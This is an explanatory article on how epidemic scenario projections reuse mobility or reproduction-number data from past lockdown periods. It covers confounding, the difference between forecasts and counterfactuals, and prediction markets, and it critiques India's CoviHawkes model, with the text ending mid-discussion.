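# Scenario projections of epidemics built from past periods of restriction

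## How infections grow and how restrictions are measured

A scenario projection of an epidemic estimates how many infections would follow under stated conditions, such as a return to lockdown or the reopening of all schools and businesses. It does not predict whether those conditions will occur. Governments used such projections during the COVID-19 pandemic, but nobody can measure behaviour under rules that have not started yet. Modellers therefore often choose a past interval when similar rules applied, called a proxy period. They measure how much people moved or how fast the disease spread during that period, then put those values into a model as though they described the future. *CoviHawkes* (Dukkipati, Gracious and Gupta, 2021) did this for India, using phone data from periods that included the strict lockdown of spring 2020.

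The method requires a way to calculate how infections multiply and a record of what people did under restrictions, which are public-health rules that limit contact or movement.

### The reproduction number and the generation interval

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects under current conditions. Infections grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Each generation of infections multiplies the one before, so small differences in R compound. Starting from 1,000 infections:

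| Generation | New infections at R = 1.2 | New infections at R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 640 |
| 5 | 2,488 | 328 |
| 10 | 6,192 | 107 |

By the tenth generation, the number of new infections differs 58-fold between the two cases. The totals over all ten generations are about 31,000 and 3,600. Errors in R compound in the same way. If the right value was 1.2 but a modeller used 1.1 from a past period, they would project 2,594 infections in the tenth generation instead of 6,192.

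Converting the table's generations into days requires the generation interval, the time from one person's infection to the infection of someone they infect. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time*, pooled published estimates and found an average of 4.95 days for the original virus, 4.35 for the Alpha variant, 3.65 for Delta and 2.99 for BA.1, the first widespread form of Omicron. Ten generations therefore take about 50 days for the original virus and about 30 for BA.1. At these intervals, an R of 1.2 means growth of roughly 29% a week for the original virus and 53% a week for BA.1.

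These are "realized" intervals, which investigators observe in the field. Restrictions can shorten them, because if people isolate once they feel ill, only their early transmissions happen. The "intrinsic" interval is the one expected in a fully susceptible population with no interventions, and estimates of it are scarce. Xu and colleagues found averages of 5.86 days for Alpha and 5.67 for Delta, and a single estimate of 6.84 for BA.1, so the intrinsic interval showed no overall shortening. The downward trend in realized intervals may therefore reflect how people were living as well as changes in the virus.

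The distinction matters because estimates of R depend on the intrinsic generation interval, as Gostic, McGough and colleagues explain in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (2020). If an analyst sets the average interval too long, the estimates of R will be too far from 1, whether R is above or below 1. If the interval is too short, they will be too close to 1. So a value of R taken from a past period is only safe to reuse together with the generation interval used to estimate it.

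### The loss of susceptible people

R also falls as an epidemic proceeds, even if nobody changes their behaviour, because more and more of the people an infected person meets are already immune. The relation is simple:

R = R₀ × S

Here R₀, the basic reproduction number, is the value of R when everyone is susceptible, and S is the share of the population still susceptible. With an R₀ of 3, R is 1.5 when half the population is immune and falls to 1 when two-thirds are. New infections fall after that, though many people still catch the disease during the decline.

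S can change quickly, as it did in India. *Seroprevalence of IgG antibodies against SARS-CoV-2 among the general population* (Murhekar, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) reports that national surveys of blood samples found antibodies in 67.6% of people in June and July 2021, up from 24.1% around the turn of the year. Most of the rise came from infection in the second wave, and some from vaccination. If antibodies gave complete protection, the susceptible share would have dropped from 76% to 32% in about six months, and the same behaviour with the same virus would have produced an R less than half as high. These conditions did not hold exactly, because antibodies wane and do not guarantee protection, and Delta had become a predominant variant between the surveys. The effect is still large enough to matter, and a value of R measured in January 2021 reflects the level of immunity at that time.

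### Two ways to compute an epidemic

Most epidemic models belong to one of two families. A compartmental model divides the population into groups, typically susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered, and moves people between them day by day. The number of people who leave the susceptible group each day depends on how many people are infectious, the share of the population still susceptible (S), and a transmission rate (β), which reflects how often people meet and how easily the virus passes between them. Exposed people become infectious after a few days, and infectious people recover after a few more. In these models, R equals β × S × D, where D is the average number of days a person stays infectious.

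The start or end of a lockdown can be modelled by changing β alone. Gostic and colleagues simulated an epidemic with this kind of model to test methods of estimating R. People spent an average of four days in the exposed group and four in the infectious group. They set R₀ to 2.0, cut it to 0.8 to imitate the arrival of restrictions, then raised it to 1.15 to imitate a partial lifting. With D at four days, β is 0.5, then 0.2, then about 0.29.

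The alternative does without compartments and computes today's infections directly from recent ones. Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026), in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, give the standard form, the renewal equation:

Iₜ = Rₜ × (w₁Iₜ₋₁ + w₂Iₜ₋₂ + w₃Iₜ₋₃ + …)

Iₜ is the number of new infections on day t, and each weight w is the probability that the generation interval lasts a given number of days. Suppose there were 150 new infections yesterday, 120 the day before and 100 the day before that, and that 20% of transmissions happen after one day, 50% after two and 30% after three. The weighted sum is 30 + 60 + 30 = 120, so there are 144 new infections today if R is 1.2 and 96 if R is 0.8. Today's figure is then used to calculate tomorrow's, and the modeller can repeat this for any number of days.

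The equation works in both directions. Divide today's infections by the weighted sum of earlier ones and the result is an estimate of R, which is the method Gostic and colleagues recommend for tracking R close to real time. Supply an assumed R instead and the result is a projection. A modeller working from a proxy period can do the first with old data and the second with the answer. (The Indian model mentioned above is a relative of this second family, with phone data helping to set R.)

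### Phone data and contact surveys

Modellers have to convert a lockdown order such as "stay at home" into a number before either kind of model can use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they mostly used two kinds of data to do this.

A mobility index measures how much people move or visit places relative to a baseline. The best known came from Google, which published daily figures for six categories of place: groceries and pharmacies, parks, transit stations, retail and recreation, workplaces, and homes. Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation* defines the baseline for each day of the week as the median for that weekday between 3 January and 6 February 2020. A value of −50% for workplaces on a Tuesday means half as many visits as on the median Tuesday in that period.

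Many modellers used Google's figures because they were free, prompt and available for most of the world. The figures cover only people who had switched on Location History, which is off by default. The baseline is not adjusted for season, so visits to parks rise in good weather whatever the rules are. Google also advises caution over spans of more than six months, because people move house, work patterns shift and the company reclassifies places, so the same value "might not indicate the same behavior" at a later date. This caution applies to any projection that carries a value from one year into the next. Google stopped adding new data in October 2022.

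Contact surveys ask people whom they have met. CoMix, the largest of the pandemic, started in the UK on 24 March 2020, the day after England's first lockdown began. Participants listed everyone they had touched or exchanged at least a few words with in person the day before, and parents answered for children. Gimma, Munday and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed the first year's 101,350 responses from 19,914 people. The average for adults under 60 ranged from 2.39 contacts a day in lockdown to 4.93 in the summer of 2020. The comparable figure from a survey in 2005 and 2006 was 11.41, more than twice the summer peak.

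Because the survey records ages, analysts can use it to build a contact matrix, a table of average daily contacts between each pair of age groups. If they repeatedly multiply the number of infected people in each age group by this matrix, the total soon grows by a fixed factor each time. This factor, called the dominant eigenvalue, is proportional to R if immunity and the virus stay the same, so analysts can use it to compare R between two periods without case data.

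England's second lockdown shows why it is useful to record contacts by age. Schools stayed open, and children aged 5 to 17 had 2.8 times as many contacts as in the first lockdown, while adults under 60 had only about 6% more. From the contact matrices, Gimma and colleagues estimated that R, leaving immunity aside, was 2.42 times its first-lockdown level if children catch and pass on the virus as readily as adults, and 1.60 times using age-specific estimates for COVID-19. Google's index has no category for schools and no breakdown by age, so it does not directly measure that difference.

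Surveys have their own weaknesses. CoMix surveyed people who had agreed to take part in online market research, and it relied on their memory. Some probably tired of the repeated questioning and reported fewer contacts. A few people with very many contacts can also distort the average, so Gimma and colleagues counted anyone reporting more than 50 contacts as having 50. But people with many contacts matter for an epidemic. *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports UK survey data in which the share of respondents with more than 20 contacts in a day was 13.7% before the pandemic, 0.4% in the first lockdown and 6.1% in September 2020. This share fell and rebounded much more steeply than the average number of contacts among adults.

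Few countries could afford a weekly survey, so modellers often estimated contacts from mobility data. The simplest rule treats contacts as proportional to visits, so halving visits halves contacts. Another squares the index of visits, on the reasoning that a half-empty shop also has half as many people to meet, so halving visits leaves a quarter of the contacts. Prestige, Coletti and colleagues (2025) checked both rules against the CoMix survey in *Estimating social contact rates for the COVID-19 pandemic using Google mobility* and found that both overestimated contacts at work and in other places outside home and school. A straight line fitted to the survey data did better, including in Belgium and the Netherlands, though in the UK visits and contacts became less closely related in the second year.

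### Why reported cases lag and undercount infections

The other way to estimate a past value of R is from case counts, which lag behind infections. Xu and colleagues estimated that symptoms of the original virus took 6.5 days on average to appear, and testing and reporting added further delays. Cases on a given day therefore reflect transmission a week or more earlier. If a lockdown starts on a Monday and reduces transmission immediately, reported cases can still rise into the following week. This is a serious problem for short proxy periods, because most cases reported in a one-week window come from infections that happened before it began. Shifting the whole curve back by the average delay helps, but Gostic and colleagues found that this still blurs sudden changes in R, such as the one a strict lockdown should produce.

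Many infections are never reported. Murhekar and colleagues estimated that India had between 22 and 28 infections for every reported case by June 2021. Underreporting does not necessarily bias an estimate of R. If testing detects one infection in 25 every week, a 20% rise in infections still produces a 20% rise in cases. But a change in the detected share can distort the estimate. If infections hold steady at 10,000 a week while wider testing raises detection from 4% to 5%, cases rise from 400 to 500, and this 25% increase could be mistaken for growth in infections. India's ratio of infections to reported cases had barely changed since the previous survey, but Germany's fell from 5.1 to 1.4 during the blood-donor study *Monitoring the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*.

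Undercounting causes much larger errors in estimates of how many people are still susceptible. By early July 2021, India had reported cases equal to about 2.2% of its population, but two-thirds of people had antibodies. A model that counted only the reported cases as immune would have treated almost the whole country as still susceptible.

Milando and colleagues also note that counts vary with the day of the week, and that some authorities publish totals over periods too long to match the generation interval. Counts for the most recent days always look too low because reports are still coming in.

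### Lockdowns and variants, 2020 to 2021

The cases in later sections rely on the dates below. The dates for England follow the periods that Gimma and colleagues used, and the rules for India follow Dukkipati and colleagues. The survey study *Deprivation and exposure to public activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* places the emergence of Alpha in the last week of England's second lockdown, so a different variant was circulating during the third lockdown than during the first.

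| Date | Place | Rules or variant |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March to 3 June 2020 | England | First lockdown, schools closed to most children |
| 25 March to 14 April 2020 | India | Strict national lockdown |
| Late March to mid-May 2020 | Ireland | First lockdown |
| Late October to start of December 2020 | Ireland | Second lockdown, schools open |
| 5 November to 2 December 2020 | England | Second lockdown, schools open |
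| Late November 2020 | England | Alpha emerges |
| December 2020 | India | Seventh "unlock" phase, most restrictions lifted |
| Late December 2020 to spring 2021 | Ireland | Third lockdown |
| 5 January to 29 March 2021 | England | Third lockdown, schools reopening on 8 March |
| March to June 2021 | India | Severe second wave, with Delta a predominant variant |
| August 2021 | India | Rules similar to December 2020, more movement |
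| Late 2021 | South Africa, then worldwide | Omicron |

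## Forecasts, scenario projections and counterfactuals

A modeller who has measured R in a past lockdown can use it in three kinds of estimate. "There will be 76,000 infections next month" is a forecast. "If the lockdown returned, there would be 20,000 infections next month" is a scenario projection. "If the lockdown had begun a week earlier, there would have been half as many infections" is a retrospective counterfactual. One model can produce all three, but they need different evidence, and different events would show them to be wrong.

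### How each kind can be wrong

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen. If nobody knows whether the government will impose a lockdown, the forecaster has to judge how likely one is and include that judgement in the forecast. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, call forecasts unconditional for this reason. Forecasters still make assumptions, but they try to account for their uncertainty about those assumptions in one set of probabilities. A forecast of a single number is wrong if a different number occurs. One outcome rarely shows whether a probabilistic forecast was wrong, but a forecaster is overconfident if events given a 90% chance happen only half the time.

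A scenario projection, by contrast, leaves open how likely its conditions are. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) describe forecasts as addressing "what will happen" and scenario projections as addressing "what would happen if". A 95% projection interval, the range around a scenario projection, should contain the outcome 95% of the time if reality matches the scenario exactly. If the lockdown in the scenario never happens, the later infection count does not directly contradict the projection, however much the two differ.

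A retrospective counterfactual describes a past that did not happen. For example, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) estimates what would have happened if England's first lockdown had started earlier. Nobody can observe that outcome, so a critic has to challenge the model, for instance by showing that it cannot reproduce the epidemic that did occur.

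Forecasts, scenario projections and counterfactuals also have different uses. Hospitals and health departments can use forecasts to allocate staff and supplies in the near term. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' models, produced forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. Its sister project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, produced projections for 12 to 52 weeks ahead, because planners wanted to compare policies over periods in which nobody could forecast behaviour or new variants well. One of its rounds compared offering booster vaccines only to certain age groups with a broader programme, to inform the committee that advises the US government on vaccination. People mostly use retrospective counterfactuals to argue about responsibility, such as whether a government acted too late.

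A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. In December 2020 the Scenario Modeling Hub included a scenario with no vaccination, although regulators had already approved a vaccine and factories were making it. Comparing that scenario with the others gave an estimate of what vaccination would achieve. Modellers often call this a counterfactual scenario, but it was still a scenario projection because it concerned the future when it was written.

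British usage differs slightly. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (2024), the Imperial College modeller Marc Baguelin reserved "projection" for an extrapolation in which current conditions stay constant, and "scenario" for one in which they change. In the terms used here, both are scenario projections, because constant conditions are also a scenario.

### A forecast as a weighted average

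Suppose a model gives 20,000 infections next month with a lockdown and 100,000 without one, and a forecaster puts the chance of a lockdown at 30%. The expected number is

0.3 × 20,000 + 0.7 × 100,000 = 76,000

A second forecaster accepts both projections but thinks a lockdown is 80% likely, and so forecasts 36,000 infections. The two forecasters agree about the virus, the population and the effect of a lockdown, but their forecasts differ by 40,000 infections because they disagree about the politics of whether there will be one. This disagreement does not affect the scenario projections, which assign no probability to a lockdown.

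An average can also hide how far apart the possible outcomes are. Neither scenario leads to anything near 76,000, so a forecaster who publishes only that number is describing an outcome that probably won't happen. It's better to average the probabilities. If the chance of more than 50,000 infections is 5% with a lockdown and 90% without, the first forecaster should put it at 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 90%, or 64.5%.

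Runge and colleagues set two requirements for turning scenarios into a forecast in this way. The scenarios must together cover the full uncertainty about whatever strongly affects the outcome, and someone must supply their probabilities, which can change as evidence arrives. None of the Scenario Modeling Hub's first 17 rounds was designed for this purpose. A government deciding whether to lock down can reasonably do without the probabilities, since it has little use for an outsider's guess about its own decision, but a hospital manager who has to hire nurses for next month needs them.

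Demographers debated the difference between projections and forecasts long before COVID-19, because governments ask them for population figures decades ahead. In *Projection and Forecasting*, Nathan Keyfitz distinguished projections, which work out the consequences of assumed birth, death and migration rates, from predictions of the actual future population. Keyfitz tested predictions by comparing 1,000 population forecasts with what later happened. Projections cannot be tested this way because, as *Introduction: The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts* explains, they are correct by definition unless someone makes an arithmetical or similar error. The paper nevertheless rejects the distinction as false, arguing that users need forecasts and will treat a projection as one, whatever the demographer calls it.

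The objection applies to epidemics too. If an institute publishes a single lockdown scenario, many readers will in effect treat that scenario as certain. A scenario projection of an epidemic is also a bolder claim than a demographer's projection, because the scenario fixes only some of the inputs, such as the rules in force. The modeller has to estimate the rest, including how people will respond to the rules. The projection can therefore be badly wrong even if the arithmetic is correct and the lockdown happens as assumed.

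Another reason to leave the weights out is that a forecast can change the policy it depends on. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a deliberately extreme example. A government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to few infections, while a forecast of 10% leads to many, so no probability the forecaster could announce would be right. Forecasting many infections without distancing and few with it would be right whatever the government does.

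The solution works if the published figures affect infections only through the policy, and if nothing else drives both the policy and the infections. The first condition fails when people read an alarming projection and stay home without being ordered to. The second routinely fails because governments impose lockdowns in response to the epidemic.

### "Given a lockdown" and "if a lockdown is imposed"

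P(Y given X) is easy to confuse with P(Y given do(X)). The first is the probability of an outcome Y in situations where X occurs. The second is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, regardless of whether it would have happened anyway. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. If Y is a large number of infections and X is a lockdown, P(Y given X) describes months in which governments chose to lock down, and P(Y given do(X)) describes what a lockdown would cause.

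Forecasts, scenario projections and counterfactuals can differ widely, as an invented example shows. In 200 months of data from many regions, cases were already rising at the start of half the months and flat at the start of the rest. A lockdown halves the month's infections in both situations, but governments mostly lock down when cases are rising.

| Cases at start of month | Months | Months with lockdown | Infections per 100,000 with lockdown | Infections per 100,000 without lockdown |
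|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 100 | 80 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flat | 100 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

The 90 lockdown months average (80 × 500 + 10 × 50) ÷ 90 = 450 infections per 100,000. The 110 other months average (20 × 1,000 + 90 × 100) ÷ 110, or about 264. Someone who compared only these averages would conclude that lockdowns raise infections by 71%.

If every region had locked down in every month, the average would have been 275, because half the months would have had 500 infections and half 50. With no lockdowns at all, it would have been 550. These are the "do" quantities, and they show the true halving. The two calculations differ only in how much weight they give the rising months, which make up 89% of the lockdown months and 18% of the others, but 50% of all months.

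Statisticians call this confounding, because rising cases cause both lockdowns and later infections. *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series* (2024) describes the same problem at a transport company whose staff raise prices when they expect high demand, so high prices coincide with high sales in the company's records. In economics, *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) distinguishes classic conditional forecasts, which need only correlations, from scenario analysis, which also requires assumptions about what causes what.

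To correct the bias, an analyst can compare months with the same trend in cases. Among months when cases were rising, there were 500 infections with a lockdown and 1,000 without, which matches the true effect. A government whose own cases are rising also needs this comparison. But it works only if the analyst has recorded everything that influenced both the decision to lock down and the number of infections. Real governments also consider hospital beds, news from neighbouring countries and private briefings. Grouping all rising months together also leaves some bias if governments lock down where cases are rising fastest.

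A government choosing a policy needs P(Y given do(X)), but a forecaster calculating a weighted average needs P(Y given X). The average over all 200 months is 347.5 infections per 100,000. A forecaster recovers it by weighting the confounded averages, 450 with a lockdown and 264 without, by how often lockdowns happen (45% of months). Using the "do" averages, 275 and 550, with the same weights gives 426, which is too high because governments in this example lock down where a lockdown prevents the most infections.

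More powerful forecasting software does not remove the problem by itself. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four general-purpose forecasting models that accept a planned future path for something the user controls, such as a price or a dose. The tests used simulated data in which the true effect of the control was known. In one version a common cause drove both the control and the outcome, and in the other the control varied independently of that cause. A model that captured the true effect would predict the same effect in both versions. All four predicted different effects, and when the common cause was hidden, the gap closely followed the confounding that theory predicts for ordinary regression. Three of the models were more confounded than regression. Supplying the common cause's future values removes the gap for regression, but more than half of it remained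 in every model. Further training on simulated interventions cut the gap by 52% to 61% and raised forecasting error by 1% to 3%.

### What a proxy period supplies

A projection from a proxy period is meant to give P(Y given do(X)), the infections that would follow if a government imposed the rules now. The raw data from the period give P(Y given X), because a government chose to impose that lockdown in particular circumstances.

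Modellers avoid the crudest version of the mistake because they start from today's number of infections, not the old lockdown's, so a high starting level in the past doesn't bias their projections. But the R or mobility they borrow from that period can still be confounded, in the opposite direction. Suppose R would be 1.5 if people were relaxed. When hospitals are full, frightened people take precautions that cut R by a fifth, to 1.2, and lockdown rules cut it by a further third, to 0.8. A modeller who measures R in the proxy period gets 0.8 and may attribute the whole reduction to the rules. If the same rules return when few people are frightened, R will be 1.5 × ⅔ = 1.0. Starting from 1,000 infections, the modeller would project 107 in the tenth generation, but there would be 1,000.

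Here, confounding makes the rules look more effective than they are, although it made lockdowns look harmful in the raw comparison of infections. A modeller can reasonably keep the value of 0.8 if the scenario includes fear ("the rules return during another hospital crisis"), but the projection then no longer covers a lockdown imposed early, while hospitals are quiet.

### Conditional questions and prediction markets

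Forecasting websites have the same difficulty. Metaculus, which collects and scores predictions from the public, offers paired questions such as "if X happens, will Y?" and "if X does not happen, will Y?". *Introducing conditional pairs* explains that Metaculus scores only the question whose condition is met. The research organisation Ought, which wrote a set of such questions, argued in *Conditional series* that comparing the two answers gives information about the impact of decisions, but conceded that the causes are hard to disentangle. A good forecaster asked about infections "if there is a lockdown in March" should reason that a lockdown in March probably means a bad February, and raise the estimate. The higher estimate is correct for the question as worded, but it would mislead a minister who wants to know what a lockdown would do.

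In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome and get their money back if the condition does not occur. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed choosing policies by comparing the prices in such markets, a system called futarchy. In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that futarchy cannot work as hoped, because the prices reflect P(Y given X), but decisions require P(Y given do(X)), the probability of Y if someone intervenes to bring about X.

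Letting prices make the decision does not automatically help. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). Traders bet on heads for each coin, the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but a bet on B is worth more, because its buyers win if other traders discover that B always lands heads, and get a refund if the price collapses on the discovery that it always lands tails. A user of the betting site Manifold set up this market, with the truth about coin B to be revealed a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that coin B's price rose to 90%, but describes the set-up as artificial.

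In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that prices go wrong in such cases, but attributed the bias to decisions based on information that appears after traders have set the price. Hanson proposed announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade, so that the price reflects all the information used in the decision. If the timing is uncertain, a new market can open before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

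The other remedy is to make some decisions at random, as in a clinical trial. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would have approved, which should improve the estimates for rejection but may leave those for approval biased. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a stricter design, for bets on whether scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Every study has some chance of being selected for repetition, and payoffs are divided by that chance, so a winning bet on a study with a 5% chance pays 20 times as much as it would if repetition were certain. This gives traders reason to bet honestly on every study.

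Critics doubt that making a few decisions at random is enough to break the link between policy and underlying conditions. The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that if 5% of decisions are coin flips and all bets on the chosen policy still count, 95% of that link survives. Settling only the bets on randomly made decisions would break it, but the essay argues that rich traders could then manipulate prices at little cost, since their bets would rarely be settled. In an example similar to a lockdown, approving an economic bailout suggests that a crisis is coming, so traders may expect worse results with a bailout even if it would help.

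## Building a projection from a past period, step by step

CoviHawkes, the Indian model mentioned at the start, can serve as a full example because its whole method fits into a few equations. Dukkipati and colleagues, computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Science, released it in September 2021, a few months after India's second wave. It forecast daily reported cases for the country, its states and more than 500 districts. Its forecasts for less than 30 days ahead were meant to help officials decide where to impose local lockdowns, which the team considered less harmful than national ones. The team also ran the national model for up to a few months ahead under four assumptions about how much people would move, and called the results a "noisy indicator" of a possible third wave. These longer runs are scenario projections in the terms used here, although the paper calls them forecasts.

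### From movement to cases

CoviHawkes works with reported cases rather than infections. It treats the number of new cases on day t, C(t), as a random draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of λ(t). Before any allowance for immunity, that average is

λ(t) = μ + w₁R(t−1)C(t−1) + w₂R(t−2)C(t−2) + … + w₂₈R(t−28)C(t−28)

Here μ is a constant background number of cases that do not stem from recent ones, and the weights w₁ to w₂₈ add up to 1. Each case raises the expected number of cases over the next 28 days, which makes this a Hawkes process, a model of events that trigger further events. It is close to the renewal equation described earlier, except that CoviHawkes multiplies each past day's cases by that day's R instead of multiplying the whole sum by today's R.

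The model then applies a discount for people it treats as immune:

Expected cases = (1 − (reported cases so far + people vaccinated) ÷ population) × λ(t)

If 3% of the population have already been reported as cases and 27% have had a vaccine, the discount cuts λ(t) by 30%. R(t) in these equations is therefore the value before accounting for immunity. With a 30% discount, an R(t) of 1.5 is equivalent to an R of 1.05 in the usual sense, so cases barely grow.

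R(t) comes from a neural network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sequence one day at a time and carries forward a numerical summary of earlier days. For each day it takes in 196 numbers: the case counts of the previous 28 days, and 28 days of Google's mobility index in six categories of place. Dukkipati and colleagues lagged the mobility figures 14 days behind the case counts to allow for the incubation period, so R on day t depends on movement from day t − 42 to day t − 15. Because R cannot be negative, the function ln(1 + eˣ) converts the network's raw output x into a positive number.

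Training searches for the values of μ, the weights and the network's parameters that make the observed case counts most probable. It therefore estimates how much R falls when offices empty, instead of using a figure set in advance. The projections combine movement from a proxy period with the link between movement and R estimated from the whole record since March 2020.

### Four past periods as four futures

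A projection soon runs past the end of both records, cases and movement. Dukkipati and colleagues filled the gap in the case record with the model's own predictions. They considered movement much harder to simulate, so they took it from four past periods. (Other modellers borrow R itself, or assume a percentage cut in contacts.)

| Scenario | Proxy period | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strict lockdown | 25 March to 14 April 2020 | Essential services, banks, food shops and e-commerce only; no transport except for essential goods; no schools, worship or gatherings |
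| Unlock phase 7 | 13 to 19 December 2020 | All businesses open, some at limited capacity; schools reopening in stages; cinemas half full; indoor gatherings of up to 100 people |
| Current conditions | 13 to 19 August 2021 | As in December 2020, but with more movement |
| No lockdown | 15 February to 3 March 2020 | None |

Movement differs by day of the week, so the team averaged each period by weekday. If workplace visits on the three Mondays of the strict lockdown had been 60%, 64% and 68% below the baseline, every future Monday in the strict-lockdown projection would be set to 64% below it. The same average week repeats until the projection ends.

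The strict lockdown lasted exactly three weeks, so each of its weekday averages comes from three days. The December and August periods lasted one week each, so their projections use a single Monday for every future Monday. The August week also included Independence Day, which fell on a Sunday in 2021, so the "current conditions" projection repeats the holiday every Sunday. Repeating an average week removes any trend within the proxy period. If people obeyed a lockdown closely in its first week and loosely in its third, the projection represents moderate compliance for months.

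With an average week for each scenario, the calculation proceeds one day at a time:

1. Calculate R for the latest day in the record. Where the movement window includes days with no data, use the scenario's average for that weekday.
2. Combine this R with the R values and cases of the previous 27 days to get λ for the next day, and apply the discount.
3. Add the predicted cases to the record as though someone had observed them.
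4. Move on one day and repeat.

### When the assumed movement takes effect

The lags determine how soon the four projections can differ. If the last day of data is day 0, day 1 is the first day with assumed movement. It enters the calculation of R on day 16, when t − 15 = 1. It first affects cases on day 17, because each day's cases depend on the R of earlier days. From day 43, when t − 42 = 1, the window contains only assumed movement. The dates below apply if the data end on 20 August 2021, the last date in the paper's averaging formula.

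| Day | Date | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 August | Predicted cases first serve as inputs |
| 16 | 5 September | Assumed movement first affects R |
| 17 | 6 September | Assumed movement first affects cases |
| 29 | 18 September | All 28 days of cases in use are predictions |
| 43 | 2 October | All 28 days of movement in use are assumed |
| 71 | 30 October | Every R in the sum comes from assumed movement alone |

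After the change on day 43, the network's running summary retains some information from older data. But from early October the projections depend almost entirely on a repeated average week, the model's own earlier output, and whatever link between movement and R the model learned in training.

The table also makes the strict-lockdown and no-lockdown projections identical for the first 16 days. Real lockdowns show up in the data sooner. The original virus took 6.5 days on average to cause symptoms. *COVID-19 testing, timeliness and positivity from ICMR’s laboratory surveillance network in India* (Ponnaiah, Abdulkader and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of two days between symptoms and sampling, with testing and data entry usually following within a day each. A typical infection therefore entered the Indian records after nine or ten days, so a sudden drop in transmission should appear there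 about a week before CoviHawkes can register it through movement.

### The projected third wave

Dukkipati and colleagues concluded from the long projections that India would have a significant third wave if movement returned to its pre-pandemic level. Cases would rise more sharply under the movement of August 2021 than under that of December 2020, because people had started to move more under similar rules. They also concluded that a mild lockdown, meaning the December 2020 conditions, "would be almost as good as a very strict lockdown".

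The comparison of mild and strict lockdowns matters most for policy. Under the mild lockdown of December 2020, every kind of business could open, while the strict lockdown had shut most of the economy. If the two really had almost the same effect on cases, a government would have little reason to choose the strict one.

Simple arithmetic can produce a result like this. In the earlier example, 1,000 infections led to about 31,000 more over ten generations at an R of 1.2, but only about 3,600 at 0.8, and would lead to about 1,500 at 0.6. On a graph that includes the 31,000, the curves for 0.8 and 0.6 look almost the same, because stricter rules can prevent few further infections once R is below 1. That would be a real finding about lockdowns if December's conditions would have kept R below 1 in late 2021. It would not hold for a more infectious variant that pushed R above 1 under mild rules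 but not under strict ones.

### What the validation covered

Dukkipati and colleagues tested the model's short forecasts on the 84 days from 27 April to 20 July 2021. They divided this period into windows of 7, 14 or 28 days, with a new window starting each week. For each window, they retrained the model on all the data up to the window's first day, then compared the total number of cases it forecast with the actual total. They scored the forecasts by the average percentage error across windows. They did the same for individual states and districts.

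This is a sound way to test a forecast, since the model never has access to the days it has to predict. However, the score compares only the totals for each window, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If cases stay level and the model is 50% too high in the first week of a two-week window and 50% too low in the second, its error for the window is zero. The validation period also covers only one phase of the epidemic. Cases were declining from May 2021, so most windows tested whether the model could follow a falling curve, while the long projections had to predict whether a new wave would start.

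The lags create a larger gap between what the team tested and what it projected. Assumed movement first affects cases on day 17, so the 7-day and 14-day forecasts contain none of it. Even if those forecasts had been perfect, they would not have shown that a week from December 2020 is a fair stand-in for the autumn of 2021. In a 28-day forecast, assumed movement affects only the last 12 days. Even on the final day, at least 16 of the 28 days in the newest movement window are observed.

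The team did not validate the long projections. It could have partially tested them by training the model on data up to the autumn of 2020, supplying the movement that Google later recorded, and comparing several months of projected cases with the real ones. This would have tested the link between movement and R over a long horizon without guessing future movement.

Dukkipati and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They warned that the long projections use stand-in values whose errors compound, and that average weeks don't capture festivals and other mass gatherings. The model also leaves out travel between regions, breakthrough infections (infections of vaccinated people), reinfections and new variants. On the tool's website, the Indian Institute of Science describes the long-term forecast as "more speculative in nature" but useful for long-term strategy.

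### Movement, tests and immunity in the Indian record

Comparing the model's inputs with Indian testing and antibody data brings up three more problems, which Dukkipati and colleagues do not discuss.

The pre-pandemic scenario uses 15 February to 3 March 2020 as its proxy period, when people in India still moved normally but hardly any infections had been recorded. *Situation of India in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Siddiqui, Wiederkehr and colleagues, 2020) reports that the country had three confirmed cases by 3 February, all of whom had recovered by 20 February, and that numbers began to surge only in early March. Laboratories had tested 2,880 samples in total by 28 February. The period therefore provides good evidence of how much people moved, but almost none of how fast the virus spread when they did.

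The lags make the pairing of movement and spread even stranger. The 28-day window of movement that starts on 15 February 2020 sets R for 28 March, three days into the strict lockdown. Every later window, up to the one ending on 24 March, also uses only movement from before the lockdown to set R for a day during it.

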